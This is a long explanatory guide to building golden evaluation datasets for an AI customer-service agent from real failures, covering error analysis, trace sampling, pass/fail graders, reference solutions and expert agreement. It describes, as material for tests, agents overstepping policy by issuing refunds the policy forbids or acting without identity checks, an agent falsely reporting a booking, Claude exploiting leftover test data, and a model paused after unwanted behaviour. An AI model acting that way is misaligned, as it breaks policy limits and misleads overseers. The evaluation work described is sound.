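# Building golden evaluation datasets from real failures: pass/fail cases, difficulty tiers, refusal balance and held-out tests

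## What a golden evaluation dataset is and why it starts from real failures

A golden evaluation dataset is a frozen, versioned set of test cases for an AI system. Each case contains an input and a rule, checked by domain experts, that decides whether the system passes or fails. Because the set stays fixed, scores from March and June come from the same tests. Teams that build products on language models use golden datasets to find out whether a new prompt or model has made the product better or worse. They often take the cases from conversations where the product failed.

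"Evaluation", or "eval", is a broader term than "golden dataset". Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an eval as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. A golden dataset supplies the inputs and the grading rules. The team still has to build the software that runs the tests and decide what score is good enough to ship.

### One failed conversation

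The shop agent is an invented example of a language model that an online shop has connected to its order database and payment system. These connections make the model an agent, which means it can act as well as write. It looks up orders and issues refunds that the shop's policy allows. It must refuse refunds that the policy rules out and requests about other people's accounts.

A customer asks for a refund on a pair of headphones, explaining that she has been travelling and has only just opened the box. The agent looks up her order and the refund policy, which shows that the return window has closed. It issues the refund anyway and sends her a friendly confirmation. She has no reason to complain, but a bookkeeper notices the payment later while going through the month's refunds.

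The full record of that session is a trace: her messages, the order lookup and its result, the policy text, the call to the payment system, and the closing message. Anthropic also uses "transcript" and "trajectory", and software vendors disagree about where one trace ends and the next begins. To turn the trace into a case, someone copies the input and its context, meaning the order's dates and the policy in force that day. They then write down the expected behaviour, which is to decline the refund and explain why, and add a rule that the case passes if the payment system holds no refund for this order at the end of the conversation.

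The grader is whatever applies the rule. A few lines of code can check for a refund. Checking in code whether the agent explained the policy correctly is harder, so a person or a second language model (usually called a "judge") has to read the reply. The refund rule deliberately ignores what the agent wrote, because the shop agent could send a polite refusal after paying out. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for the same reason, since a flight-booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

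Each attempt at a case is a trial. One trial is rarely enough, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. An agent that passes a case in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of passing three in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). That matters for a shop, where many customers will describe much the same situation. The pass rate is the share of trials or cases that pass, and anyone who reports one has to say which they counted.

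The harness is everything around the model that the team can change without retraining it, such as the prompt, the tools and the control code. (Some engineers also use the word for the software that runs the tests.) A score always measures the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example in which a model may finish a long task with a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler one. So if the shop rewrites the prompt and keeps the model, it has a new system to test.

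"Golden" means that the dataset has been checked. τ-bench, Sierra's public test of customer-service agents, needed more checking. In its original airline part, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*: incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy, and ambiguous descriptions. A developer studying an agent's failures on those 50 tasks could easily spend the time on mistakes the agent had not made.

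OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) calls a golden set a "living, authoritative reference" to the judgement of a company's most skilled experts, while others describe it as frozen. Version numbers mostly reconcile the two descriptions. Each version stays fixed while people compare scores on it, and what the experts learn in the meantime goes into the next one.

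### Why a public benchmark is not enough

Most published AI scores come from benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. A product evaluation tests one product, including its prompts, tools and data. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a question-and-answer guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its product evals might check that it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, does little to predict whether the agent will do either.

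Even a good score on a customer service benchmark may not carry over to a shop with its own policy and order database. Frontier models routinely passed more than 80% of τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) added a banking domain, in which the agent has to find its instructions among 698 documents. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of those tasks, and supplying the relevant documents directly raised the figure only to about 40%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% with search. Sierra set out to write a harder test, so some of the drop is by design, and newer models will do better. But the new tasks were still customer support, and models passed far fewer of them once the policies and records changed.

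Benchmarks are also poor at locating faults. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describe developers who run a big benchmark, see the overall score rise or fall slightly, and cannot tell what caused the change. They suggest testing single, observable actions, such as whether an agent runs a web search when someone asks about today's weather. They also keep the big benchmarks to check whether the whole task gets done. When the shop's failure is recorded as "issued a refund after the window closed", a developer can start fixing it right away.

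### Regression suites and capability suites

A low pass rate is a problem in a regression suite but expected at first in a capability suite. A regression suite tests things the agent already does well, so the team expects a pass rate near 100%, and a drop means a recent change broke something. A capability suite tests things the agent still gets wrong, so its pass rate should start low and rise as the agent improves.

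Cases move between the two suites. The shop agent fails the headphones conversation when someone first writes it up, so the case starts in the capability suite. Once a fix makes the agent pass it reliably, the case can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to the regression suite, where it shows whether the fault has come back.

The pass rate to aim for depends on whether a suite tests capability or regression. hamel.dev warns that a team passing 100% of its evals is probably not testing the system hard enough, and that 70% may be more informative. That advice makes sense for a capability suite, but in a regression suite, 70% means that nearly a third of what used to work has stopped working. One golden dataset can hold both kinds of case, provided the team labels each case by kind and reports the two pass rates separately.

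### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have long written a test for every bug they fix. *When a Bug is Found* (Wells, 1999) describes this as a rule of Extreme Programming, a method of developing software in short cycles with constant testing. If a bug reaches customers, Wells recommends writing the test before debugging starts. Writing it helps the customer define the problem concisely and gives the programmers a failing test to work on, so they know when they are done. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not count a reported bug as fixed until they have added tests that would expose it. They have accumulated thousands of tests this way over the years.

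The word "gold" comes from a different field, where people label data by hand so that others can score a machine against the labels. Search engines are an early case. Starting in the late 1950s, researchers in the United Kingdom built the Cranfield collection, which Stanford NLP Group's *Standard test collections* describes as the pioneering test collection. It contains 1,398 abstracts of aerodynamics articles, 225 queries, and a relevance judgement for every query-abstract pair, about 315,000 in all. The standard judgement is binary, relevant or not relevant, and Stanford NLP Group's *Information retrieval system evaluation* calls it the "gold standard" or "ground truth".

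Machine learning researchers adopted both the practice and the term, though hand-made labels have not always deserved the name. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) examined a common shortcut in language processing, in which software marks up a sentence's grammar and people correct the output. The people drifted towards the software's answers, which can make the labels worse than ones made from scratch. The experiments concerned grammar, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect on refund decisions. Still, it seems prudent to have a reviewer decide what the shop agent should have done before reading what it did.

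A golden dataset built from failures combines regression testing with hand-checked labels, but the combination is imperfect. In ordinary software, a test that passes today will normally pass tomorrow if nobody changes the code. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, points out that conventional regression testing deals with enumerable code paths, whereas an agent in public use has a distribution of behaviour in an open environment. The shop agent may pass the headphones case on one trial and fail it on the next. It may also refuse the traveller every time but give in to a customer who has been ill.

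### Why start from failures

A failure from real use comes with a real input. Developers who invent test messages tend to write tidy ones that include the order number and make one request at a time. The headphones customer gave a plausible excuse, which may well have caused the agent to fail. A real failure also comes with a concrete fault, which makes the pass/fail rule easier to write. A line of code can check for "no refund on this order", whereas people could debate at length what counts as "handles refunds well".

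Averages can hide faults of this kind. Meng tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution with 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages, by as much as 9 points. Meng's remedy is to record each failure separately, repair it, and retest it in later versions. The pilot, which covered 81 answers from one site, supports the claim that averages hide problems, but Meng acknowledges that it did not test whether the remedy reduces them.

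Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are "a great start", and that teams lose time because they think they need hundreds. A small set is enough early in development because most changes then have large effects, which are easier to detect. A mature agent improves in smaller steps and needs more cases, or harder ones. Sets built for a particular product often grow to 100 or more cases, according to hamel.dev. Both guides draw on practical experience, and neither compares teams that followed the advice with teams that did not. But 20 cases take little time to write, and a support queue or bug tracker will often contain them already.

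The two guides disagree about writing tests before any failure has occurred. Anthropic recommends building evals for planned abilities before the agent has them. hamel.dev generally advises against this, because a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict, and effort spent on imagined errors is mostly wasted. It makes an exception for specific constraints where success is already clear. The shop has at least one such constraint, that the agent must never refund an order on somebody else's account, and it makes sense to test this before a violation happens. Where success is less clear, the case for waiting for real failures is stronger. Reading traces to find and group failures is called error analysis.

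### Three dangers

If a set contains only failures like the headphones case, where the agent should have refused, an agent that refuses every customer scores 100%. Anthropic faced a similar problem with web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that need a search risks producing an agent that searches for almost everything, so the team also wrote cases that the model should answer from what it already knows.

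Such a set also represents only past faults that somebody noticed. Complaints miss some faults, since users who got more than they were owed seldom write in. Search evaluation has a similar gap. Stanford NLP Group explains that in the large collections the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built since 1992, assessors judged only documents that some competing system had ranked near the top, so a relevant document that every system missed has no label. The set also leaves out the shop's ordinary, successful conversations, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often the agent serves customers correctly.

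Suppose a developer reads the headphones case and tunes the prompt to it by adding a line saying that travel is no excuse for a late return. The case now passes, and the customer who was ill still gets her refund. Stanford NLP Group calls it plainly wrong to report results on a collection after tuning a system to do well on it, because the score then overstates how well the system will do on new queries. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise requires keeping gold labels out of prompt examples and training data. A product team therefore needs a held-out set that developers may not read, separate from the working set they use.

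A workable order for the whole job is:

1. Read traces from real use and choose the failures worth testing.
2. Write each one up as a case with a clear rule for pass and fail.
3. Allow for the fact that these cases are in the set because the agent failed them.
4. Add cases until the set tests acting as well as refusing.
5. Sort the cases into easy, hard and adversarial.
6. Work out how many cases and trials the decision needs.
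7. Hold part of the set back from everyone who tunes the agent.
8. Freeze the set, and correct or retire cases only in a new version.

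## Finding failures and choosing which become test cases

A bug tracker and a support queue will supply the first failures, but only the ones somebody reported. The headphones refund never reached the shop's support queue, and the bookkeeper found it mostly by luck. Finding others like it requires error analysis, which includes reading conversations that nobody complained about.

### From traces to failure types

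Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt their procedure from qualitative research. They start with about 100 traces, chosen to cover different kinds of user and request. One person who knows the domain reads them and writes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong, a step known as open coding. At the shop, this should be someone whose job is handling refunds. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, also ask for a pass or fail verdict on each trace, and for notes that a new employee could understand. "Bad refund" is too terse, so the reviewer might instead write "Refunded headphones after the window closed because the customer had been travelling", which will still make sense in six months.

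The expert reads the first 30 traces unaided. After that, a language model can search the rest for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. According to hamel.dev, seeing a model's guesses earlier can bias the expert, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would recognise. A detailed checklist can do the same, because reviewers concentrate on its items and overlook everything else.

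*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It used five language models for the first round of coding, arguing that researchers' own intuition brings bias and omissions. Both worries are reasonable, and neither source compares the two orders. For the shop, it seems safer to have the expert read first, since the expert knows things about refunds that the model doesn't.

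A bad session often contains several mistakes, and Husain and Shankar recommend noting the first. To identify it, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if a given step had been right and everything before it unchanged. If the answer is clearly no, the step is a plausible origin. Suppose a customer has two orders. The shop agent opens the wrong one, applies the policy to it correctly, and refuses a refund that the other order qualified for. The customer sees a refusal, but the expert should record that the agent opened the wrong order. Making the agent more generous with refunds would leave that fault in place and probably add a new one.

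Counting every later symptom would also give too much weight to sessions that went wrong early. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. They studied agents doing long technical tasks, so the figure may not hold for short chats about refunds.

The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as an agent failing to give a tracking link because it has no tool for fetching one. hamel.dev advises diagnosing causes later, because readers who don't stop to do so get through more traces and write better notes.

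Next the expert groups the notes into types, a step researchers call axial coding. Husain and Shankar aim for fewer than ten types. When Husain worked on an assistant for apartment leasing, the main types were awkward conversation flow, failed handoffs to a human, and trouble rescheduling appointments. A ready-made label such as "hallucination" would have given the developers much less information. Jarmak found a similar problem with an early list of types, which left out the failures that turned out to dominate the project's traces.

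The failure types will change as you read, so the early traces need rereading. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a manual review of 900 agent traces without preset categories. When a pattern appeared in a later model's traces, the researchers went back and checked the earlier models' traces for it.

Finally, the expert counts the failures of each type and keeps reading until new traces neither reveal a new type nor change an existing one. Husain and Shankar treat 100 traces as a rough minimum. Jarmak calls that number "an unmeasured protocol choice", which seems fair. If a failure occurs in 1% of sessions, there is about a 37% chance that 100 random traces contain no example of it (0.99^100). So the expert may well stop finding new types while failures this common remain undiscovered.

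The evidence that a language model could do all this reading has improved but is still mixed. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) published 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model then scored 11% at identifying both the place and the type of an error. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each step separately. Depending on the kind of task, 62% to 64% of the errors it flagged matched the human marks on both place and type, compared with 15% and 1% when the same model read each trace in one go. Madvil, Dym and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an evaluation vendor. Their measure also covers only the errors that the system flagged, so missed errors don't lower the score.

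In a different test, Rahman and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in a long run. The best of six frontier models succeeded in fewer than a third of runs, and a small model they trained on human labels did better. For now, models look useful for suggesting traces and grouping notes, with a person making the final decision.

### Which traces to read

A busy product creates far more traces than anyone can read. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares five ways to choose which ones to review. The table applies these to the shop.

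| Method | What it picks | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any trace, with equal probability | Rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| Clustering | Some traces from each group of similar ones | Differences that the grouping ignores, such as whether the return window had closed |
| Extreme values | The longest or slowest sessions, or those with the most tool calls | Failures in short, ordinary sessions |
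| Classifier flags | Sessions that a rule or model marks as suspicious | Kinds of failure that nobody has described yet |
| Complaints | Sessions with negative feedback | Failures that users don't notice or don't report |

Users rarely complain about failures. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described restarting the conversation or trying another tool when things went badly, and some inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

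People also complain about some faults more than others. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with AI models. About 57% mentioned conversational quality, including long-winded answers, while 24% mentioned a failure to carry out the task. A team that relied on complaints might end up with many test cases about tone.

Long sessions are a fairly good place to look for failures. In the Google study, negative conversations lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 4 for neutral ones. But length may mostly indicate a difficult task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which the link between length and failure reversed after controlling for difficulty.

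A user's messages can reveal a failure even when the user never clicks a feedback button. *TRACE* (2026) lists signs such as rephrasing a request, repeating a question, or changing the subject abruptly. It also treats a sudden end to the session as a strong signal. That would work badly at the shop, where many satisfied customers close the window as soon as they have their refund.

OpenAI has used this kind of evidence to look for faults that nobody had thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, assessed whether ChatGPT had caused the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped the findings into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's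 written rules for its models' behavior.

In one example, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without asking or making a backup. The user's annoyed reply revealed the fault, which would have been hard to see from the code alone. In another, ChatGPT ended nearly every message with the same offer to continue, which is harmless once but irritating after eight turns. Tests of single replies would probably have missed both failures.

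A doubling is useful, but reviewers still have a lot to read. Sheahan reports the ratio without the underlying rates, so it's unclear how many flagged conversations contained no violation. Other detectors have also done only moderately well. In *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), 17.8% of the conversation labels recorded dissatisfaction, and the best models beat that baseline by up to 15 percentage points on a measure that rewards ranking the unhappy users first.

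Searching by customer sentiment would not have found the headphones refund, because the customer was delighted. Nam and colleagues point out that sentiment reflects how users see an answer, and they can be happy with a wrong one. The shop can catch other late refunds by comparing its payment records with the dates on which return windows closed, but only because someone now knows to look for them. To find faults nobody knows about yet, hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch.

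### What 600 traces tell the shop

Suppose the shop's expert reads 400 random traces and finds 28 failures, then reads another 200 that complaints or automatic checks had flagged and finds 62. In this invented example, a flagged trace is more than four times as likely to contain a failure as a random one, so flagging helps the expert find failures with less reading.

The shop's failure rate is 28 out of 400, or 7%. The rate among flagged traces is 31%, which mostly measures how well the flags work. Pooling everything gives 90 out of 600, or 15%, but this isn't a meaningful failure rate because it depends on how many flagged traces the expert read. Reading 400 of them instead of 200 would have raised the pooled rate without any change in the agent.

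The same caution applies to the types. The 90 failures break down as follows.

| Failure type | Count | What it costs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid refund refused | 27 | The customer loses money and perhaps trust | Code looks for the refund |
| Wrong order or amount | 21 | Money goes astray, in either direction | Code compares the refund with the order |
| Refund outside policy | 18 | The shop loses money | Code looks for a refund that shouldn't exist |
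| Information lost during the session | 15 | The customer repeats things, or gets a wrong answer | Often needs a person or a judge |
| Action without an identity check | 9 | A stranger may get at someone's account | Code checks the order of the tool calls |

Customers who don't get their money complain, which probably raised the count of refused refunds, so we can't conclude that they are 50% more common than refunds outside policy. To compare how common the types are, the expert would have to count them among the 28 random failures, and the counts would be small because five types share those 28. The 62 flagged failures are still good material for test cases.

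Sampling more responses per prompt can reveal many more failing prompts even when the overall failure rate barely changes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With 5 responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and with 150 per prompt, 7.54% were, so 5 were enough to estimate the rate. But the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

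The researchers also tried to predict which apparently clean prompts would fail later. They ranked the prompts by similarity to known failures, and the top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random selection. A more elaborate trained model raised this only to about 2.5 times. Picking the longest prompts did worse than chance for Qwen, although it helped with a second model. So once the shop has one failure involving a traveller with a late return, searching for similar messages is an easy way to find the next.

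### Which failures to turn into cases

Not all 90 failures need a test case. The shop should consider how much harm each one does, how often it happens, how likely it is to come back after a fix, and how much the check will cost. I know of no sensible formula for combining these factors, and I found none in the sources.

Frequency is the easiest of these to measure, so it is also the easiest to overrate. Jarmak notes that a common error from which the agent recovers may matter less than a rare one that does serious damage. Actions without an identity check are the smallest group in the table, but most people would put them first because a single one could expose a customer's account. They are also easy to detect, since a few lines of code can confirm that the agent verified the customer before acting on the order.

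Lost information is harder to judge because it often takes the whole conversation to tell whether the agent forgot something that mattered. The check may therefore need a language model as judge. hamel.dev recommends building a judge only for problems that the team expects to work on repeatedly, because it needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. When lost information leads to a wrong refund, the shop can check the refund in code and avoid most of that work.

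Some failures need only a fix. Suppose an agent never tells customers how long a refund takes because the prompt never asked it to. Adding a sentence to the prompt solves the problem. hamel.dev recommends fixing such gaps first and building automated checks for the failures that persist. This is looser than the Extreme Programming rule of writing a test for every bug, mainly because tests of language models cost more to run and maintain.

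It is hard to know that a problem has gone away. In the Qwen experiment, 16% of the prompts with five clean responses produced an unsafe one when Broadwater and Broadwater sampled them more deeply. A developer who changes the prompt, tries the conversation twice and sees two good answers therefore has little evidence that the fix worked. That hardly matters if the problem was a missing sentence about delivery times, but if it was a refund to the wrong person, the shop should write the test case even if the fix appears to work.

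### Private data and synthetic traces

The shop's traces contain names, addresses and purchases, and the people building the dataset may have no right to read them. hamel.dev suggests starting with real conversations the team is allowed to inspect, perhaps from test users or from customers who agree to share them. OpenAI similarly limited its sentiment work to conversations from users whose settings permitted it. If no such conversations are available, employees who already have access to the traces can review them as part of their normal work.

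Another option is to edit the traces. Redaction software misses things, so a person has to check its output, and the edits must preserve whatever made the agent fail. If the software blanks out every date in the headphones conversation, nobody can tell that the return was late. Moving all the dates by the same number of days hides the real ones but still shows that the return was late. Names need similar care in cases about identity, because the agent has to see whether two names match.

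Synthetic conversations, which a language model writes, come last on the list. They are most useful before a product has users, or for a known failure that rarely appears in real traffic. Asking a model for "test queries" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones. hamel.dev suggests choosing a few dimensions along which requests vary and writing 20 combinations by hand. One combination for the shop might be a late return, a sympathetic excuse and a partly used product. A model can then add more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each one into a message.

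The team then runs the messages through the real agent, and the expert reads the traces like any others. These traces can reveal faults, but they can't show how common those faults are, because the team decided how many requests of each kind to write. Models also tend to miss the quirks of specialised documents and write unconvincing messages in less widely used languages. As soon as the shop has real traces, it should use them to replace the synthetic ones, or at least to check them.

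### Writing tests before anything has failed

Anthropic argues for writing evals before an ability exists, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an edge case differently. To write the test, they have to agree on what the agent should do. Anthropic also builds features that depend on abilities models may gain in a few months. With the tests already written, the company can run them on each new model to see which of those abilities it has.

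Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to *Should I practice eval-driven development?* because so few failures can be predicted. They disagree with Anthropic partly because Anthropic is mostly talking about writing tasks, each with a definition of success, while they are talking about writing evaluators for particular errors, which can be expensive when they involve a judge. They make an exception for clear constraints, which would presumably cover many of Anthropic's planned abilities. The two sides may be even closer in practice, since Anthropic's workshop *Eval-driven agent development* starts with an agent that already works some of the time, and participants write 10 cases and watch it fail them.

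There is still disagreement about how much a team can foresee. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) presents SURF, a tool that searches for failures before release, and reports using it to find unintended behaviour in frontier models. That is some evidence that teams need not wait for users to find every failure. But somebody still has to think of the kind of failure to look for, because SURF needs a description of it.

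OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes building evaluations from failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods, then paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways. It built new evaluations from the incidents, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

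OpenAI reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is the best support here for building tests from real failures. But this is one company's account, and the other changes make it hard to say how much the evaluations contributed. OpenAI still considers testing before release essential, so the episode doesn't settle the argument in Husain and Shankar's favour.

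The shop can write test cases before it sees any failures when its policy already states the right answer. If it plans to let the agent handle exchanges next month, and the rules for exchanges are written down, someone can write a dozen cases this week and check them in code. It is much harder to guess whether customers will find the agent's explanations of those rules confusing, so for that the shop would do better to wait for the first traces.

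## Writing a failure up as a clear pass/fail case

The largest group among the shop's 90 failures is the 27 valid refunds that the agent refused. In one of these cases (invented, like everything else about the shop), a customer ordered a desk lamp on 2 March, received it on 9 March, and asked for her money back on 5 April. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and she asked on day 27. The agent counted 34 days from the order date instead and told her that the window had closed.

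The trace shows what went wrong. To turn it into a test, someone has to decide where the test starts, recreate what the agent could see, and write a rule that correctly passes or fails new replies.

### Rebuilding the situation

hamel.dev recommends "N-1 testing", which means giving the agent the opening turns of a real conversation and testing what it does next. The lamp customer began by asking about a return, and the agent asked for her order number and email address. She sent both, adding that the lamp was unused and that she wanted the money back on her card. The case stops there, so the agent has to look up the order and work out the dates itself. If the agent had already told her "30 days from the order", the cut would have to come before that message. Otherwise the case would test whether the agent can correct its own mistake, which is a different skill.

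A shorter version may be enough. If the agent still refuses when the customer puts everything in one message, the shop can drop the earlier turns, and later failures will be easier to diagnose.

The agent might also reply with a question, such as whether it should go ahead. That is sensible, but the agent would fail the case if the conversation ended there. So the case includes a fixed answer, "Yes, please", which the test software sends after the agent's first question. Longer conversations often need a second language model to play the customer, which makes the results less repeatable.

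Next, the shop builds a small test database with the lamp order, the return policy as it stood that day, and the same customer's January order for a kettle, whose return window really has closed. The kettle order is included because opening the wrong order is one of the shop's known failure types. The test also has to set the agent's clock to 5 April, since an agent that saw today's date would be right to refuse the lamp return.

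Every trial needs a fresh copy of this database. If the first trial refunds the lamp and the second uses the same records, the agent will see that the customer already has her money, decline to pay again, and fail. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from earlier trials.

Some agents need far more elaborate test environments than a refund database with two orders. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, who had advised a startup whose agent repairs servers. The startup hoped for a shortcut, but the practical answer was to build a simulated server cluster that the team could fill with realistic data and rewind.

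Finally, someone replaces the customer's personal details and shifts all the dates by the same amount, and the shop runs the old agent on the edited case to check that it still refuses.

### The grader and the reference solution

The expected outcome is a refund of $40, the lamp's full price, to the customer's card, with no other payment from the shop. This makes it a should-do case, one that passes only if the agent does what the customer asked. After the conversation, the grader checks that the payment records show exactly one refund, of $40 for the lamp order. It also checks the log of tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund.

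The grader must check only what the agent can work out from the conversation, the policy and its tools. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that break this rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a real bug report and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details that the bug report never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the report described, including one problem that described a single bug but had tests for three.

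The shop could easily do the same. Suppose a colleague refunded the lamp and added a $5 voucher as an apology. A grader that required exactly what she did would fail every agent that followed the policy.

To catch such mistakes, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every grader. For the lamp, this is a short script that verifies the customer, opens the right order, refunds $40 and sends a message. The shop runs the grader on the script, which must pass, and on the original failed conversation, which must fail. If the payment system stores amounts in cents and the grader checks for 40 instead of 4000, the script will fail, and the shop will find the bug before mistaking it for an agent error. Testing an agent that does nothing is also worthwhile, since some graders let it pass.

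One reference solution can't show that the grader accepts other good answers. The original programmer's fix passed even the SWE-bench tests that required a particular function name. So it seems sensible to write a second reference solution that takes a different route, such as asking the customer to confirm before paying.

The finished record looks like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID and version | refund-017, version 1 |
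| Kind | Should-do |
| Source | Customer complaint; failure type "valid refund refused" |
| Input | The customer asks to return a lamp; the agent asks for her details; she gives them, says the lamp is unused, and asks for the money on her card |
| Fixed answer | "Yes, please", after the agent's first question |
| Context | Test database with the lamp order ($40, ordered 2 March, delivered 9 March) and an older kettle order; that day's policy; clock set to 5 April |
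| Expected outcome | The customer gets $40 back for the lamp and nothing else |
| Pass rule | Exactly one refund, for the lamp order, of $40, after an identity check |
| Reason | The policy counts 30 days from delivery |
| Reference solutions | Two scripts, one paying directly and one asking first; both pass |
| Old failure | The original conversation; it fails |
| Expert verdicts | Two experts, working separately, both say "refund" |

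The "reason" field is easy to leave out, but if the shop ever changes its return window, it shows which cases need correcting.

### Would two experts agree?

Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict and could pass the task themselves. To test the lamp case, the shop gives a second refund expert the conversation, the order records and the policy, but not the expected outcome. She writes down what the agent should do and grades a few of its replies. If she would refuse the refund, one of the experts has misread the policy or the policy is unclear.

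Experts may also rely on information that isn't in the record, such as a phone call they remember from last week. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) examined 24 benchmarks of AI misbehaviour and found eight with defects that changed the label. In four of the eight, nobody could have worked out the label from the situation shown. Only one reader classified each item, so the counts are rough.

hamel.dev is wary of panels, and advises most small and medium-sized companies to give one expert the final say. This is compatible with Anthropic's test if the second expert checks whether the case is clear and the first still sets the standard. When the two disagree, hamel.dev suggests asking which part of the rule caused the disagreement, adding a definition or an example, and regrading the replies that the change affects.

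Once the experts have graded many replies, the shop can measure their agreement. The plain percentage is flattering because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

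Suppose, in an invented example, that the experts grade 40 replies.

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 20 | 4 |
| First expert fails | 2 | 14 |

The two experts agree on 34 of 40 replies, so p_o is 0.85. The first expert passes 60% of the replies and the second passes 55%, so p_e is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.69.

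Kappa becomes erratic when nearly every reply gets the same verdict. If both experts had passed 34 replies and split on the other six, three each way, they would still agree on 85%. But chance agreement would now be 86%, and kappa would be about −0.08. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators rated a model's summaries of court judgments, calls kappa unstable in this situation and uninformative on its own. The shop should report the raw counts alongside kappa. It will probably learn more from reading the six disagreements than from kappa or the agreement rate.

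### Criteria drift

Experts also change their minds as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

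Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs whose items were mostly proper nouns. One participant gave some bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier ones.

In this study, nine people spent about an hour on someone else's task, so we can't use it to estimate how much a refund expert with a written policy would drift. But *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) also found that people's standards shifted between two rounds of rating research ideas. Some control ideas appeared in both rounds, so the researchers could measure each person's shift and subtract it. The shop can use the same method by mixing a few already graded replies into each new batch.

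Drift can improve a case. After 20 replies, the shop's expert might notice that the agent sometimes grants a valid refund "as a one-off exception", which leaves the customer misinformed about her rights. The expert can add a criterion and regrade the earlier replies.

Relaxing a criterion is riskier. An expert who has watched the agent skip the identity check 30 times without harm may start to consider this normal. Any change to a rule should therefore be based on the policy, not on what the agent usually does.

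### Grading the outcome or the path

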